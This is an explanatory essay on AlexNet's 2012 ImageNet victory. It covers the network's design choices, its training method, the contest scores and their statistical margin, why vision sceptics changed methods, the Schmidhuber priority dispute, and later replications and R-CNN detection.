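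The benefit comes during training. Backpropagation multiplies the rate of change at each unit by the slope of the unit's curve. At x = 3 the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so only a hundredth of the correction reaches the layer before. After two such units only a ten-thousandth is left. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive total, and the correction passes through at full strength. (For a negative total the slope is 0, and the unit learns nothing from that image.)

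Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster than the same network with tanh. This measures training speed on a small dataset, and they do not report training an ImageNet network with tanh. They say they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using the older activation functions. That seems right, because if the factor of six carried over to ImageNet, a single training run would have taken more than a month, and Krizhevsky needed many runs.

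### Two graphics cards

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip for drawing three-dimensional scenes, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Neural networks also need this kind of calculation. Krizhevsky had two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for about $500 each. One card's 3 GB of memory was too little for the network he wanted, so he put half of the filters on each card.

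The cards exchange data only at certain layers to save time on copying. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers use only the maps on their own card, which is why their depth in the table is 48 or 192 instead of 96 or 384. Filters in the third layer use all 256 maps, and the fully connected layers also take input from both cards.

The team compared this design with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most convolutional layers. The two-card network's top-1 error was 1.7 points lower and its top-5 error 1.2 points lower, and it trained slightly faster. The gain in accuracy came from the larger size that the second card made possible, and there is no sign that splitting a network helps in itself. If anything, the comparison understates the benefit of size, because the one-card network kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full width, which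 made it well over half as large as the other.

Splitting the network across two cards caused the first-layer filters on one card to become largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other specialised in it. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

Krizhevsky later abandoned the split. The version he trained for his 2014 paper has a single column of filters and 0.2% more parameters. Training took 98 hours on one newer card and about 16 hours on eight. When he used eight cards, each one processed its own batch of images in the convolutional layers, which have few weights to synchronize. In the fully connected layers, each card held a portion of the weights, because copying them all would be slow.

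### Normalisation and pooling

After the ReLU, the first two layers apply what Krizhevsky and colleagues call response normalisation:

b = a / (k + α Σ a²)^β

Here a is a unit's output and b is its new value. The sum covers the outputs at the same position in five neighbouring feature maps, including the unit's own. The team used the validation images to choose the constants k = 2, α = 0.0001 and β = 0.75.

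Suppose a unit's output is 10. If the four neighbouring maps have zeros at that position, b is 10 / 2.01^0.75, or about 5.9. If one of them has an output of 100, b drops to 10 / 3.01^0.75, or about 4.4. A strong response in one map therefore weakens the others, roughly as active neurons in the brain inhibit the neurons around them. The analogy is loose because the order of the maps, and so which maps are neighbours, is arbitrary. Normalisation lowered the top-1 error by 1.4 points and the top-5 error by 1.2. On CIFAR-10 it cut a smaller network's error from 13% to 11%.

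Pooling traditionally divides a feature map into separate blocks. AlexNet takes the largest value from 3 × 3 blocks that start two positions apart, so neighbouring blocks overlap. Compared with separate 2 × 2 blocks, this lowered top-1 error by 0.4 points and top-5 error by 0.3. Effects this small are hard to interpret because Krizhevsky and colleagues give one figure for each change and don't indicate how much the error varied between training runs. In Krizhevsky's 2014 experiments, top-1 error differed by 0.3 points between two runs that used different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs.

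### Overfitting

A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about ten bits of information, so 1.2 million labelled images supply about 12 million bits. With 60 million parameters, AlexNet could easily memorise its training images, and the workshop slides say that "it overfits a lot".

The simplest remedy was to vary the images. Each time the program used a training image, it cut a 224 × 224 patch from a random position in the 256 × 256 square and sometimes mirrored it. The team counted 2,048 possible versions of each image (32 × 32 positions, mirrored or not), but most are nearly identical, so they add far less information than 2,048 distinct images would. Krizhevsky and colleagues give no error rate for a network trained without the patches, saying only that it overfitted so badly that they would have had to use a much smaller one.

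They also varied the colours. The program finds the three directions in which the red, green and blue values of ImageNet's pixels vary most. It then shifts all the pixels of an image by a random amount along each direction, with larger shifts where the natural variation is larger. The result resembles the same scene in different light, so the image's label still applies. This lowered top-1 error by more than one percentage point. Neither alteration slowed training, because the computer's main processor prepared new images while the graphics cards were busy with the previous ones.

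The team also used patches in testing, averaging the network's probabilities over ten patches from each image: the four corners, the centre, and their mirror images. On the 2010 test images, this reduced top-1 error from 39.0% to 37.5% and top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%.

The remaining defence was dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) had introduced that July in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. AlexNet uses it in layers six and seven. For each training image, the program sets each unit's output to zero with a probability of one half. A unit then can't depend on particular other units to correct its mistakes, and must learn something that is useful in many combinations. The two layers have 8,192 units, so there are 2^8192 possible combinations of active units. All of them share the same weights, and each training image uses one.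 In testing, all the units are active and the program halves their outputs, which approximates an average over all the combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

It is uncertain how much dropout helped on ImageNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues report "substantial overfitting" without it, but no error rate. Hinton and colleagues tested an earlier version of the network on the 2010 data and report a top-1 error of 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. A gain of six points would be the largest of any ingredient, but the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers. The paper's appendix explains this, though its main text presents the two networks as otherwise the same. In the same paper, dropout reduced the error from 16.6% to 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.7% to 19.7% on TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings. So dropout probably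 helped AlexNet, though perhaps by less than six points.

### The training run

The program calculated the error on 128 images at a time and then updated every weight w:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg
w ← w + v

Here g is the rate at which the error changes with w, averaged over the 128 images, ε is the learning rate, and v is the size and direction of the current step. The term −εg is the ordinary step of backpropagation. The term 0.9v, called momentum, carries over nine-tenths of the previous step. If v starts at 0, ε is 0.01 and g is 2 for two updates in a row, the weight moves by −0.02 and then by −0.038. The steps would grow towards −0.2, ten times the original size, if g stayed at 2. They would largely cancel out if g kept changing sign.

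The term −0.0005εw, called weight decay, pulls each weight slightly towards zero. Weight decay is usually used to limit overfitting, but here it also lowered the error on the training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues say the network needed it to learn, but they do not explain why.

The learning rate started at 0.01. The team manually divided it by ten whenever the validation error stopped falling, which happened three times. The weights started as small random numbers, and the team set the biases in several layers to 1 so that the ReLUs would receive positive inputs and start learning early.

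Training made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images in five to six days, or roughly 900,000 updates at well over 200 images a second. The images took up only 27 GB on disk. While the graphics cards trained on one batch, the computer copied the next into their memory, altered the images in a third, and loaded a fourth from disk.

### The scores

Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 contest data, whose test labels were public. The table compares their results with those of the best rivals. A dash marks a top-1 figure missing from the official 2012 results or from the team's discussion of its entries.

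| Test images | Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner, six models averaged | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Best result published since, Fisher vectors | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| 2010 | AlexNet, one network | 37.5% | 17.0% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, Fisher vectors | – | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, one network | – | 18.2% |
| 2012 | One network pretrained on a larger ImageNet release | – | 16.6% |
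| 2012 | Five networks averaged | – | 16.4% |
| 2012 | Seven networks averaged, two of them pretrained | – | 15.3% |

(The abstract on the conference's website for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* still gives 39.7% and 18.9% for the 2010 data, apparently from an earlier draft.)

The 15.3% therefore comes from averaging the probabilities of seven networks. Five of them had the design described above and differed only slightly from one another. The other two had a sixth convolutional layer. The team first trained these two on the whole autumn 2011 release of ImageNet, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then continued training them on the contest's images. According to the slides, averaging is easy with softmax because all the networks produce outputs on the same scale, whereas the scores of support vector machines need adjusting first.

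The entry beat the runner-up by 10.9 points. One ordinary network accounts for 8.0 of those points, averaging five networks adds 1.8, and including the two pretrained networks adds the last 1.1. That last gain can't be credited to the extra images alone, because averaging seven networks also works better than averaging five. For a single network, the larger release and the sixth layer together cut the error from 18.2% to 16.6%.

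ImageNet's official results show that AlexNet would have won without the extra training data that the contest allowed. The team also submitted a five-network entry that used only the supplied images, and its error of 16.4% was almost ten points lower than the runner-up's. Averaging several networks did not give AlexNet an unfair advantage, because the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, also combined several classifiers. Three groups of specialists using the standard method finished within a point of one another, with errors of 26.2% for ISI's best entry, 27.0% for Oxford's, and 27.1% for the joint entry from Xerox and the French institute INRIA.

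The 18.2% figure for one network comes from the validation images, which the team had also used to choose its settings, because it could not score every model on the secret test labels. Where the team had both validation and test scores, they never differed by more than about 0.1 points, so tuning can't explain much of the lead.

The names of the submitted files suggest that the winning entry was built slightly differently from the published description. The winning file's name lists seven model numbers and the other's lists five, but only four appear in both. The team may have replaced one of the five networks before adding the two pretrained networks. One label contains "2009" and another "2011", so perhaps one of the pretrained networks was trained on an older release. Both explanations are guesses, and neither affects the scores.

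AlexNet's lead was broad as well as large. In the organisers' analysis of the 2012 results, AlexNet beat ISI on nearly every category and for every number of guesses allowed, so lenient top-5 scoring did not create the gap. AlexNet's biggest advantage in accuracy was 52 percentage points, on weasels. ISI's biggest was six points, on fountains, which could easily be luck with about 100 test images per category. Hand tools were hard for both methods. AlexNet's worst category was the ladle, with 31% accuracy, and ISI's was the spatula, with 8%.

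The team also won the contest's localisation task, in which a program had to name the object and draw a box around it. Its error was 33.5%, against 50.0% for Oxford. The lead was less uniform here, because Oxford did better on some of the categories whose objects were hardest to locate.

AlexNet's error rate was higher on a much longer list of categories. A version with a sixth convolutional layer was tested on the autumn 2009 release of ImageNet, which has 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories, with half of the images held back for testing. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best previously published result.

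### New, borrowed and discarded parts

Most of AlexNet's components came from earlier work. Convolution, pooling and backpropagation were decades old, and the name "rectified linear unit" came from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe training on altered copies of images as the most common way to reduce overfitting. AlexNet's two columns of filters resemble those in an earlier GPU-trained network by Dan Cireşan and others, though Cireşan's columns did not exchange data. Dropout was new, but Hinton's group had released it before the contest. The overlapping pooling and the exact form of normalisation departed from usual practice, and the network was one of the largest of its kind.

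The team did not first train the network on unlabelled images, an approach Hinton and others had worked on for years. They skipped this step to keep the experiments simple, although they expected it would help. They won without it, using 1.2 million labelled images.

Later networks changed or dropped several of AlexNet's more unusual parts. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that nobody clearly understood why such networks performed so well, and developed a way to show which image patterns activate the units in each layer. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they found some dead units in the first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus made the early filters smaller, moved them in shorter steps, and beat AlexNet on ImageNet. Krizhevsky dropped the two-column layout in 2014.

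ReLUs, dropout and random patches stayed in use longer than response normalisation, which researchers replaced with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a unit's outputs by their average and spread over the current batch of images. Researchers may have given up on response normalisation too soon. *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* (Miller et al., 2022) found that a related method still improves the network, most of all when combined with newer kinds of normalisation.

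The discarded parts account for only a minor share of AlexNet's lead. The second GPU, response normalisation and overlapping pooling lowered top-5 error by 1.2, 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points respectively. Nobody reported removing all three at once, but if their effects add up, they total 2.7 points. On the 2010 data, a single AlexNet led the best Fisher vectors by 8.7 points. The other six points must then come from learned features in a deep network, many labelled images, and enough computation and protection against overfitting to use them. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected results to improve further "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

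## Why the 2012 result persuaded sceptics

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the sceptics. He recalls telling Hinton that only results on the real-world datasets vision researchers used themselves would convince them. Neural networks had done well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on the tiny images of CIFAR-10, but vision researchers regarded both as toys. Malik likes to think the conversation helped inspire AlexNet. Hsu credits the idea to Sutskever, and both accounts may be right.

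Malik had asked for a particular kind of evidence, and within a year or two of getting it most of the field had changed its methods. One way to set out the case for changing is as an argument with six premises:

1. Vision researchers already accepted the ImageNet contest as a test of object recognition.
2. The organisers scored the entries on labels that the entrants had never seen.
3. AlexNet's lead was too large to come from luck or tuning.
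4. The network contained little expert knowledge of vision.
5. Other groups could rerun it, with released code and two consumer graphics cards.
6. More data and computing power promised further gains.

If these premises are all true, a researcher who had predicted that networks would never learn to recognise objects from labelled examples should drop the prediction and try a network. This argument is a reconstruction from later accounts by participants and historians, and several of the participants were on the winning side. Some of the premises are also too strong as stated.

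### A test that the sceptics used

The teams that lost in 2012 came from established vision groups at Tokyo, Oxford, Amsterdam, INRIA and Xerox. Having chosen to enter, they could hardly dismiss the scoring afterwards. The organisers ran the contest with the people behind PASCAL VOC, which vision researchers already knew, and announced the results at a workshop of a leading vision conference. In the interview collection *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a lot of stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood to start changing minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks the change might have come many years later or not at all.

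The organisers also had no stake in neural networks. Li's first reaction was disbelief, according to Understanding AI. She writes that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Losing teams had little reason to distrust the result, because the organisers had expected a different winner and kept the test labels secret.

Vision researchers still had reservations about the test, though. A common criticism was that the objects in ImageNet photographs were too large and central, which made them easy to recognise. Russakovsky and colleagues found that, in the 2012 images, the object filled 35.8% of the picture in an average ImageNet category and 24.1% in an average PASCAL VOC category. They replied that ImageNet had far more categories, and that its 537 categories with the smallest objects also averaged 24.1%. That is a fair answer on difficulty, but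 in the 2012 contest programs were tested on only one kind of object per photograph, which they had to name or both name and locate by drawing a box around one example. The contest did not include object detection, in which a program must find every object in a cluttered scene, until 2013.

Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, to a room with people standing at the back. Afterwards, LeCun called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers weren't convinced. Malik, who was there, remembers that everyone was impressed but that people argued about how widely the result would apply. They asked whether the network would also help with object detection, and whether other groups could get it to work. Some also worried that the training method, which only takes steps that reduce error, might get stuck at a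 poor solution.

The 2012 contest gave sceptics a result they had to take seriously, on a task they recognised as a real one. It didn't convert them on its own, and many went back to their laboratories to check what it hadn't settled.

### How large the margin was

Suppose for a moment that AlexNet and the runner-up had each faced their own random sample of 100,000 photographs. Chance in the choice of photographs would then blur each error rate a little. The standard error of the gap, which measures the typical size of this blur, is

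SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n is the number of images. With p₁ = 0.153, p₂ = 0.262 and n = 100,000, it comes to

√( 0.1296/100,000 + 0.1934/100,000 ) ≈ 0.0018

or 0.18 percentage points. The gap of 10.9 points is about 60 times as large. Chance produces a gap of even five standard errors less than once in a million tries.

Both programs labelled the same photographs, so their errors were not independent. Let b be the share of images that only the runner-up got wrong, c the share that only AlexNet got wrong, and n the number of images. The gap in error rates, b − c, is 0.109, and its standard error is √( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ). The gap would be 54 standard errors if the two programs never failed on the same image, and 111 if AlexNet failed only where the runner-up also failed. The actual figure is between these two, and probably well above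 54, because a blurred or crowded photograph is hard for any program.

The organisers also checked how much the error rates depended on which images were in the test set. They drew 100,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, rescored the entries on that sample, and did this at least 20,000 times. In 99.9% of the samples, AlexNet's error was between 14.9% and 15.7%, and the runner-up's was between 25.7% and 26.7%.

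A stricter comparison leaves out the extra training images behind the 15.3%. The gap is then 9.75 points, or about 54 standard errors if the samples are independent. (Russakovsky and colleagues write that until 2014 the rules limited teams to the supplied images, which is hard to square with the official 2012 results, where the winning entry appears with its extra data.)

With 100,000 images, almost any difference is statistically significant. The runner-up from Tokyo beat Oxford by 0.8 points, which is about four standard errors, but such a small gap gave Oxford no reason to give up its method. AlexNet's lead was persuasive because it was large compared with the other differences in the contest. The winner had led by 5.4 points in 2010 and by 5.2 in 2011, and three groups of specialists finished within a point of one another in 2012.

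AlexNet improved by ten points on a level that several expert groups had reached and none had got past. The Tokyo laboratory cut its own error from 36.0% in 2011 to 26.2% in 2012, almost exactly as much as AlexNet's lead, but it was catching up with earlier work. Its new entry used Fisher vectors, and Xerox had already used them to reach 25.8% in 2011.

Tuning can't account for the lead, because AlexNet's validation and test scores hardly differed, and it kept its advantage over Fisher vectors when Recht and colleagues collected new photographs years later. But only one team entered a deep network in 2012, and Krizhevsky was an exceptionally good programmer who had spent a year adjusting it, so the result may have reflected his skill more than the method. Testing on more images could not settle that, so the sceptics wanted to see whether other people could repeat it.

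### How much expert knowledge the network contained

In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues draw the general lesson from AlexNet that methods carefully engineered by someone who understands the subject do not scale as well as a general-purpose learning procedure. They argue that, with enough data and computation, learning does better on complicated tasks that involve many different, noisy clues.

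They are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they write that even ImageNet is too small to specify the task completely, so the network needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have". Convolution supplies some of this knowledge, and the altered training images supply more. The team trained the network on mirrored and recoloured copies, which in effect built in the assumption that a leopard is still a leopard when it faces the other way or the light changes.

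None of this is knowledge about leopards, but SIFT contains none either, and its designer also wanted to cope with changes of light and small shifts of position. SIFT's designer fixed the measurements themselves, whereas AlexNet's designers fixed only the kind of computation and let the labelled images determine what it measured. In this sense AlexNet needed little expert knowledge, though it did need a good deal of expertise in programming graphics cards and training networks.

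The sceptics had predicted that vision systems would need careful design by people who understand the task in detail. AlexNet was direct evidence against this view because it learned its features from data. If a better hand-designed feature had won by the same ten points, vision researchers would have adopted it and kept their views.

The 2012 result did not answer the sceptics' other complaint, that a trained network offers no insight into how to build a vision system. Sceptics who switched had to give up some hope of understanding their own programs, though perhaps less than it seemed. In interviews by Goldblum and colleagues, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argues that the older methods had always relied on an extraordinary amount of feature engineering, and that nobody had a satisfying theory of that either, although theorists could explain the classifier that used the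 features. He recalls that computer vision practitioners used to say one great hand-made feature was worth far more than any difference between learning algorithms.

### The code of 2012 and the code of 2025

Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, so a university group could afford to repeat it. Krizhevsky and colleagues also released cuda-convnet, their library for running convolution and the other operations needed to train such networks on an Nvidia card. It came with the settings for a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, so readers could reproduce that network exactly.

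The program that trained AlexNet was an extended version of this library. The Computer History Museum in California and Google released its code to the public only on 20 March 2025. Google owned the code because it had paid $44 million for the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up after the contest. Hsu, a curator at the museum, first asked Krizhevsky about a release in 2020. According to the museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), a team at Google then worked with the museum for five years to secure the release. Part of the work was identifying the right version among many. Hsu adds that many of the programs called "AlexNet" on public code-sharing sites are recreations based on the paper.

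Other groups had the paper, the library, the training images and affordable hardware, but apparently not the original training program, so the usual claim that anyone could rerun AlexNet with the released code is a little too strong. For the sceptics, rebuilding the program from a description may have been better evidence than a rerun, which mainly shows that a program works as reported, because a rebuild shows that the method doesn't depend on one programmer's undocumented tricks. By the 2013 contest, where most entries used deep convolutional networks, at least nine teams had errors below 16.4% on the same test images.

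### The promise of further gains

In October 2012 the evidence for further gains was thin, a trend across a few results. Krizhevsky and colleagues had two comparisons in which a larger network did better, and in one of them the larger network had also trained on more images. They also reported that their results had kept improving as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and that it was still many orders of magnitude smaller than the part of the brain that recognises objects.

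Deep learning compared well with hand-designed features. The best error with hand-designed features had not fallen since 2011, and faster computers alone were unlikely to change that. A young researcher choosing between the two approaches did not need to be sure that networks would keep improving, because finding out took only two graphics cards and a few weeks.

### Successes that did not convert the field

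Neural networks had impressed people before AlexNet. In the 1990s banks used LeCun's digit-reading networks to process cheques, and at one point these networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. Vision researchers saw this only as a success with digits. Several later results resembled AlexNet's much more closely, and comparing them with it suggests which premises mattered most.

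The closest earlier work came from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. Dan Cireşan and others there trained deep convolutional networks on graphics cards and won four image-recognition contests in 2011. One was on recognising traffic signs. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives the winning error as 0.56%, half that of human test subjects, a third that of the next-best neural network, and a sixth that of the best non-neural method.

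In February 2012, eight months before the Florence workshop, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber extended the approach to other tasks in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They trained several networks on differently processed versions of the images and averaged the outputs. The error on MNIST was 0.23%, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. On scanned Chinese characters it was 6.5%, against 10.0% for the best earlier method, and on CIFAR-10 it was 11.2%, against 18.5%. They also argued that big networks with enough labelled data do not need the initial training on unlabelled images that many researchers then thought important.

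Most of the premises also hold for the traffic-sign result, which came from a controlled competition. Its lead was larger than AlexNet's in relative terms (AlexNet's error was a little over half the runner-up's), and even on a test set of about 12,500 signs it was roughly 16 standard errors. The networks learned their features from pixels, and training 25 of them took 37 hours on four graphics cards.

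The work lacked a test that vision researchers regarded as their own problem. Hsu says that the contests used smaller datasets and that the results could not move the field, but the datasets were not smaller in every way. The collection of Chinese characters had about 939,000 training images, almost three-quarters as many as the ImageNet contest, and 3,755 categories, nearly four times as many. But each image was a single character, drawn in the middle of a grey square 48 pixels wide. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to recognise, and the program received them already cropped. Sceptics could accept these results and still doubt that networks could recognise a weasel in long grass.

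This is the closest the history comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that the choice of test mattered a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because Hinton was also much better known than Cireşan, and people may have paid more attention to him for that reason.

### The priority dispute

Schmidhuber has long maintained that his laboratory succeeded with deep networks before AlexNet. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he dates the first superhuman visual pattern recognition to the traffic-sign contest. He describes the ImageNet winner as a variant of the kind of network his group introduced in 2011, and says his team had won eight international contests since 2009. Two of those wins were in 2012, for finding dividing cells in images of breast tissue and for tracing neurons.

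He has a strong case on the technical point. Both systems can fairly be described as deep convolutional networks with max pooling, trained on graphics cards by supervised learning alone, with the predictions of several networks averaged. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite two of the Swiss papers.

There are several replies to Schmidhuber's claim. AlexNet was much larger than Cireşan's networks, and it used dropout, and rectified linear units instead of the older tanh function. Both groups built on work by Fukushima and LeCun, and Krizhevsky already had his own program for training convolutional networks on a graphics card when he began on ImageNet in 2011. Schmidhuber concedes in his survey that traffic signs are a highly restricted domain and that children are still much better at recognising things in general. His claim is about who first made the method work, and he may well be right about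 that. Hsu's reply is about which result changed other people's minds, so the two don't really disagree.

### Google's network and speech recognition

The choice of test cannot be all that mattered, or a Google project from the same year should have done better. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections to compress and reconstruct ten million unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos. One of its units responded to faces and could tell them from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When the team retrained the network without the frames containing faces, the best unit's accuracy was only 72.5%, no better than a simple filter's. Other units responded to cats and to human bodies.

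The team then added labels and tested the network on all 22,000 categories of ImageNet, whose photographs vision researchers took seriously. It reached 15.8% accuracy, a relative improvement of 70% on the best earlier result, which must have been about 9.3%. But it was not a contest entry, and it was still wrong five times out of six, so it did not look like a replacement for existing methods. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Hardly any university could repeat that, so sceptics outside Google had no practical way to check the result or build on it.

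Vision researchers had little reason to follow deep learning's earlier results in speech recognition, because they did not work on speech datasets. In 2009 Hinton's group used Nvidia hardware to train a speech recognition network, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. The speech results probably did help AlexNet's case later. Hsu notes that success with images, after success with speech, would suggest that deep learning was a general-purpose method.

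| Result | Task | How it was scored | Lead over other methods | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Photographs, 1,000 categories | Contest, hidden labels | Error 15.3% against 26.2% | Two consumer graphics cards |
| Traffic signs, 2011 | Cropped signs, 43 types | Contest | Error one-sixth of the best non-neural method's | Graphics cards |
| Google's network, 2012 | Photographs, 22,000 categories | Team's own test | Accuracy 15.8% against about 9.3% | 1,000 machines |

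### Whether data and hardware did the work

One objection is that AlexNet contained hardly any new ideas, and that sceptics were responding to ImageNet and faster chips. Understanding AI comes close to this view, finding few design differences between AlexNet and the networks LeCun built in the 1990s. One that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. The winners say in their epilogue that the essential missing ingredient was Li's dataset.

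The hardware figures also support the objection. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that graphics cards added another factor of 50 to 100. If those factors apply to AlexNet, training it on a 1991 desktop computer would have taken roughly 100,000 years. Nobody could have made such a network work in the 1990s, so the researchers who gave up on large networks then were not being foolish.

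Data and hardware explain why a deep network could win in 2012 and not in 1998, but not why it beat Fisher vectors. Every team in the contest had the same training images and could buy graphics cards. The Amsterdam group had used one in 2011 to train the support vector machine in its winning localisation entry, yet its classification error that year was 31.0%, five points higher than Xerox's. More data and faster chips did little for a method whose features could not improve with either.

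The smaller ideas, such as rectified linear units and training on random patches of the images, also mattered more than the objection implies. The team reported that without them the network would have had to be smaller. Nobody entered an enlarged copy of LeCun's 1998 design in the contest, though one might have won even without these ideas.

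## From one contest to the whole of machine learning

The sceptics had left the Florence workshop unsure whether other groups could get such a network to work, whether it would help with object detection, and whether its training method would reliably find good solutions. The questions about replication and detection had clear answers within about two years. The question about training still had no theoretical answer in 2017, though most vision researchers had stopped waiting for one by then.

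### Repeating the result

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, had retrained AlexNet by October 2013. They extended Krizhevsky's released library and followed the published training method with two small changes (*DeCAF*; Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013). They squashed each photograph into a square instead of cropping it, and left out the random colour shifts. Their network had a top-1 error of 42.9% on the 2012 validation images, compared with 40.7% for a single AlexNet. The colour shifts had reduced the error by more than a percentage point for Krizhevsky's team, so the Berkeley group thought omitting them probably explained much of the gap.

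In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) report the same 2.2-point shortfall for a network they trained with newer software. They also worked at Berkeley and shared members with the other team, so the two results together amount to little more than one replication.

The 2013 contest is better evidence, because most of its entrants came from neither Toronto nor Berkeley. It drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. Amsterdam and Oxford, two of the specialist groups that had lost to AlexNet in 2012, now did better than AlexNet had. Amsterdam cut its top-5 error from 29.6% to 14.3%, and Oxford from 27.0% to 15.2%. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, reached 13.6%. The method still took some skill to apply. A team from Saint Petersburg State University listed the AlexNet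 paper among its main references but had an error of 20.9%.

### The contest from 2013 to 2015

The table gives the winning error rates. For 2012 to 2014, they are the best results using only the supplied training images. Training on extra images lowered the 2012 rate to 15.3% and the 2013 rate to 11.2%.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Use of deep convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% | One team of six |
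| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | "Vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% | "Almost all" teams |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% | – |

The last column's descriptions for 2013 and 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, who don't give exact shares. They add that by 2014 all the top contestants relied heavily on convolutional networks.

Much of the improvement came from adding layers. AlexNet had eight layers with weights. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) used 16 to 19 layers of very small filters and came second to Google in that year's contest, with an error of 7.3%. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used up to 152 layers and won the following year.

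Progress was slower when a program also had to draw a box around the object. From 2012 to 2014 the winning classification error fell by 59%, but the best localisation error fell by only 26%, from 34.2% to 25.3%. The workshop's question was about detection, a harder version of this problem.

### Finding every object in a photograph

A detection program draws a box around each object it finds, and scorers check how well each box overlaps the true one. They divide the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together, and the usual threshold for a correct box is 0.5. If a box is 100 pixels square and sits 25 pixels too far to one side, the ratio is 7,500/12,500 = 0.6, which passes. At 50 pixels, it is 5,000/15,000 = 0.33, which fails. A second box on the same object also counts as a mistake.

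The score for each category is its average precision. Suppose that a set of photographs contains four cats, and that a program's boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The share of its boxes that are correct so far is 1 when it finds the first and second cats, and 0.75 when it finds the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0. Its average precision is roughly (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69%. The overall result, mean average precision, is the mean of these scores over all categories.

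The sceptics were right to doubt that success in classification would carry over. In 2013, a year after AlexNet, ImageNet held its first detection contest, and most of the leading entries used convolutional networks in some way. One from the University of Toronto scored 11.5%, and one from the University of Illinois scored 1.0%. Amsterdam won with 22.6%, but it still used hand-designed colour features to find the objects and a convolutional network only to rescore the results.

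Girshick and colleagues set out to settle the matter on PASCAL VOC, the benchmark that vision researchers had used for detection for years. Malik was one of the team. They write that researchers at the 2012 workshop had "vigorously debated" whether AlexNet's result would extend to exactly this task. Their system, R-CNN (regions with CNN features), works as follows:

1. An existing program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object of any kind.
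2. The system stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels, whatever its shape, and includes a narrow strip of the surroundings.
3. A retrained AlexNet turns each region into 4,096 numbers.
4. For each category, an SVM scores every region from those numbers.
5. Where regions with high scores for the same category overlap too much, the system keeps the best one.
6. A last step corrects the position and size of each remaining box.

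PASCAL VOC had too few labelled objects to train a network of AlexNet's size, so the Berkeley team first trained the network on the ImageNet contest images. They then replaced its last layer, which had 1,000 outputs, with one that had 21, for the 20 PASCAL categories and "background". In a second round of training, known as fine-tuning, they trained the network on the stretched regions with a learning rate a tenth of the original, so that it would adapt without losing what it had learned.

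R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 PASCAL VOC test. The best earlier system on the leaderboard scored 40.4%, and the popular deformable part model, which used HoG features, scored 33.4%. The closest comparison is an Amsterdam system that proposed regions the same way but described them with SIFT and related features. It scored 35.1%, while R-CNN without its box correction scored 50.2%. On the 2012 test, R-CNN scored 53.3%, a relative improvement of over 30% on the previous best.

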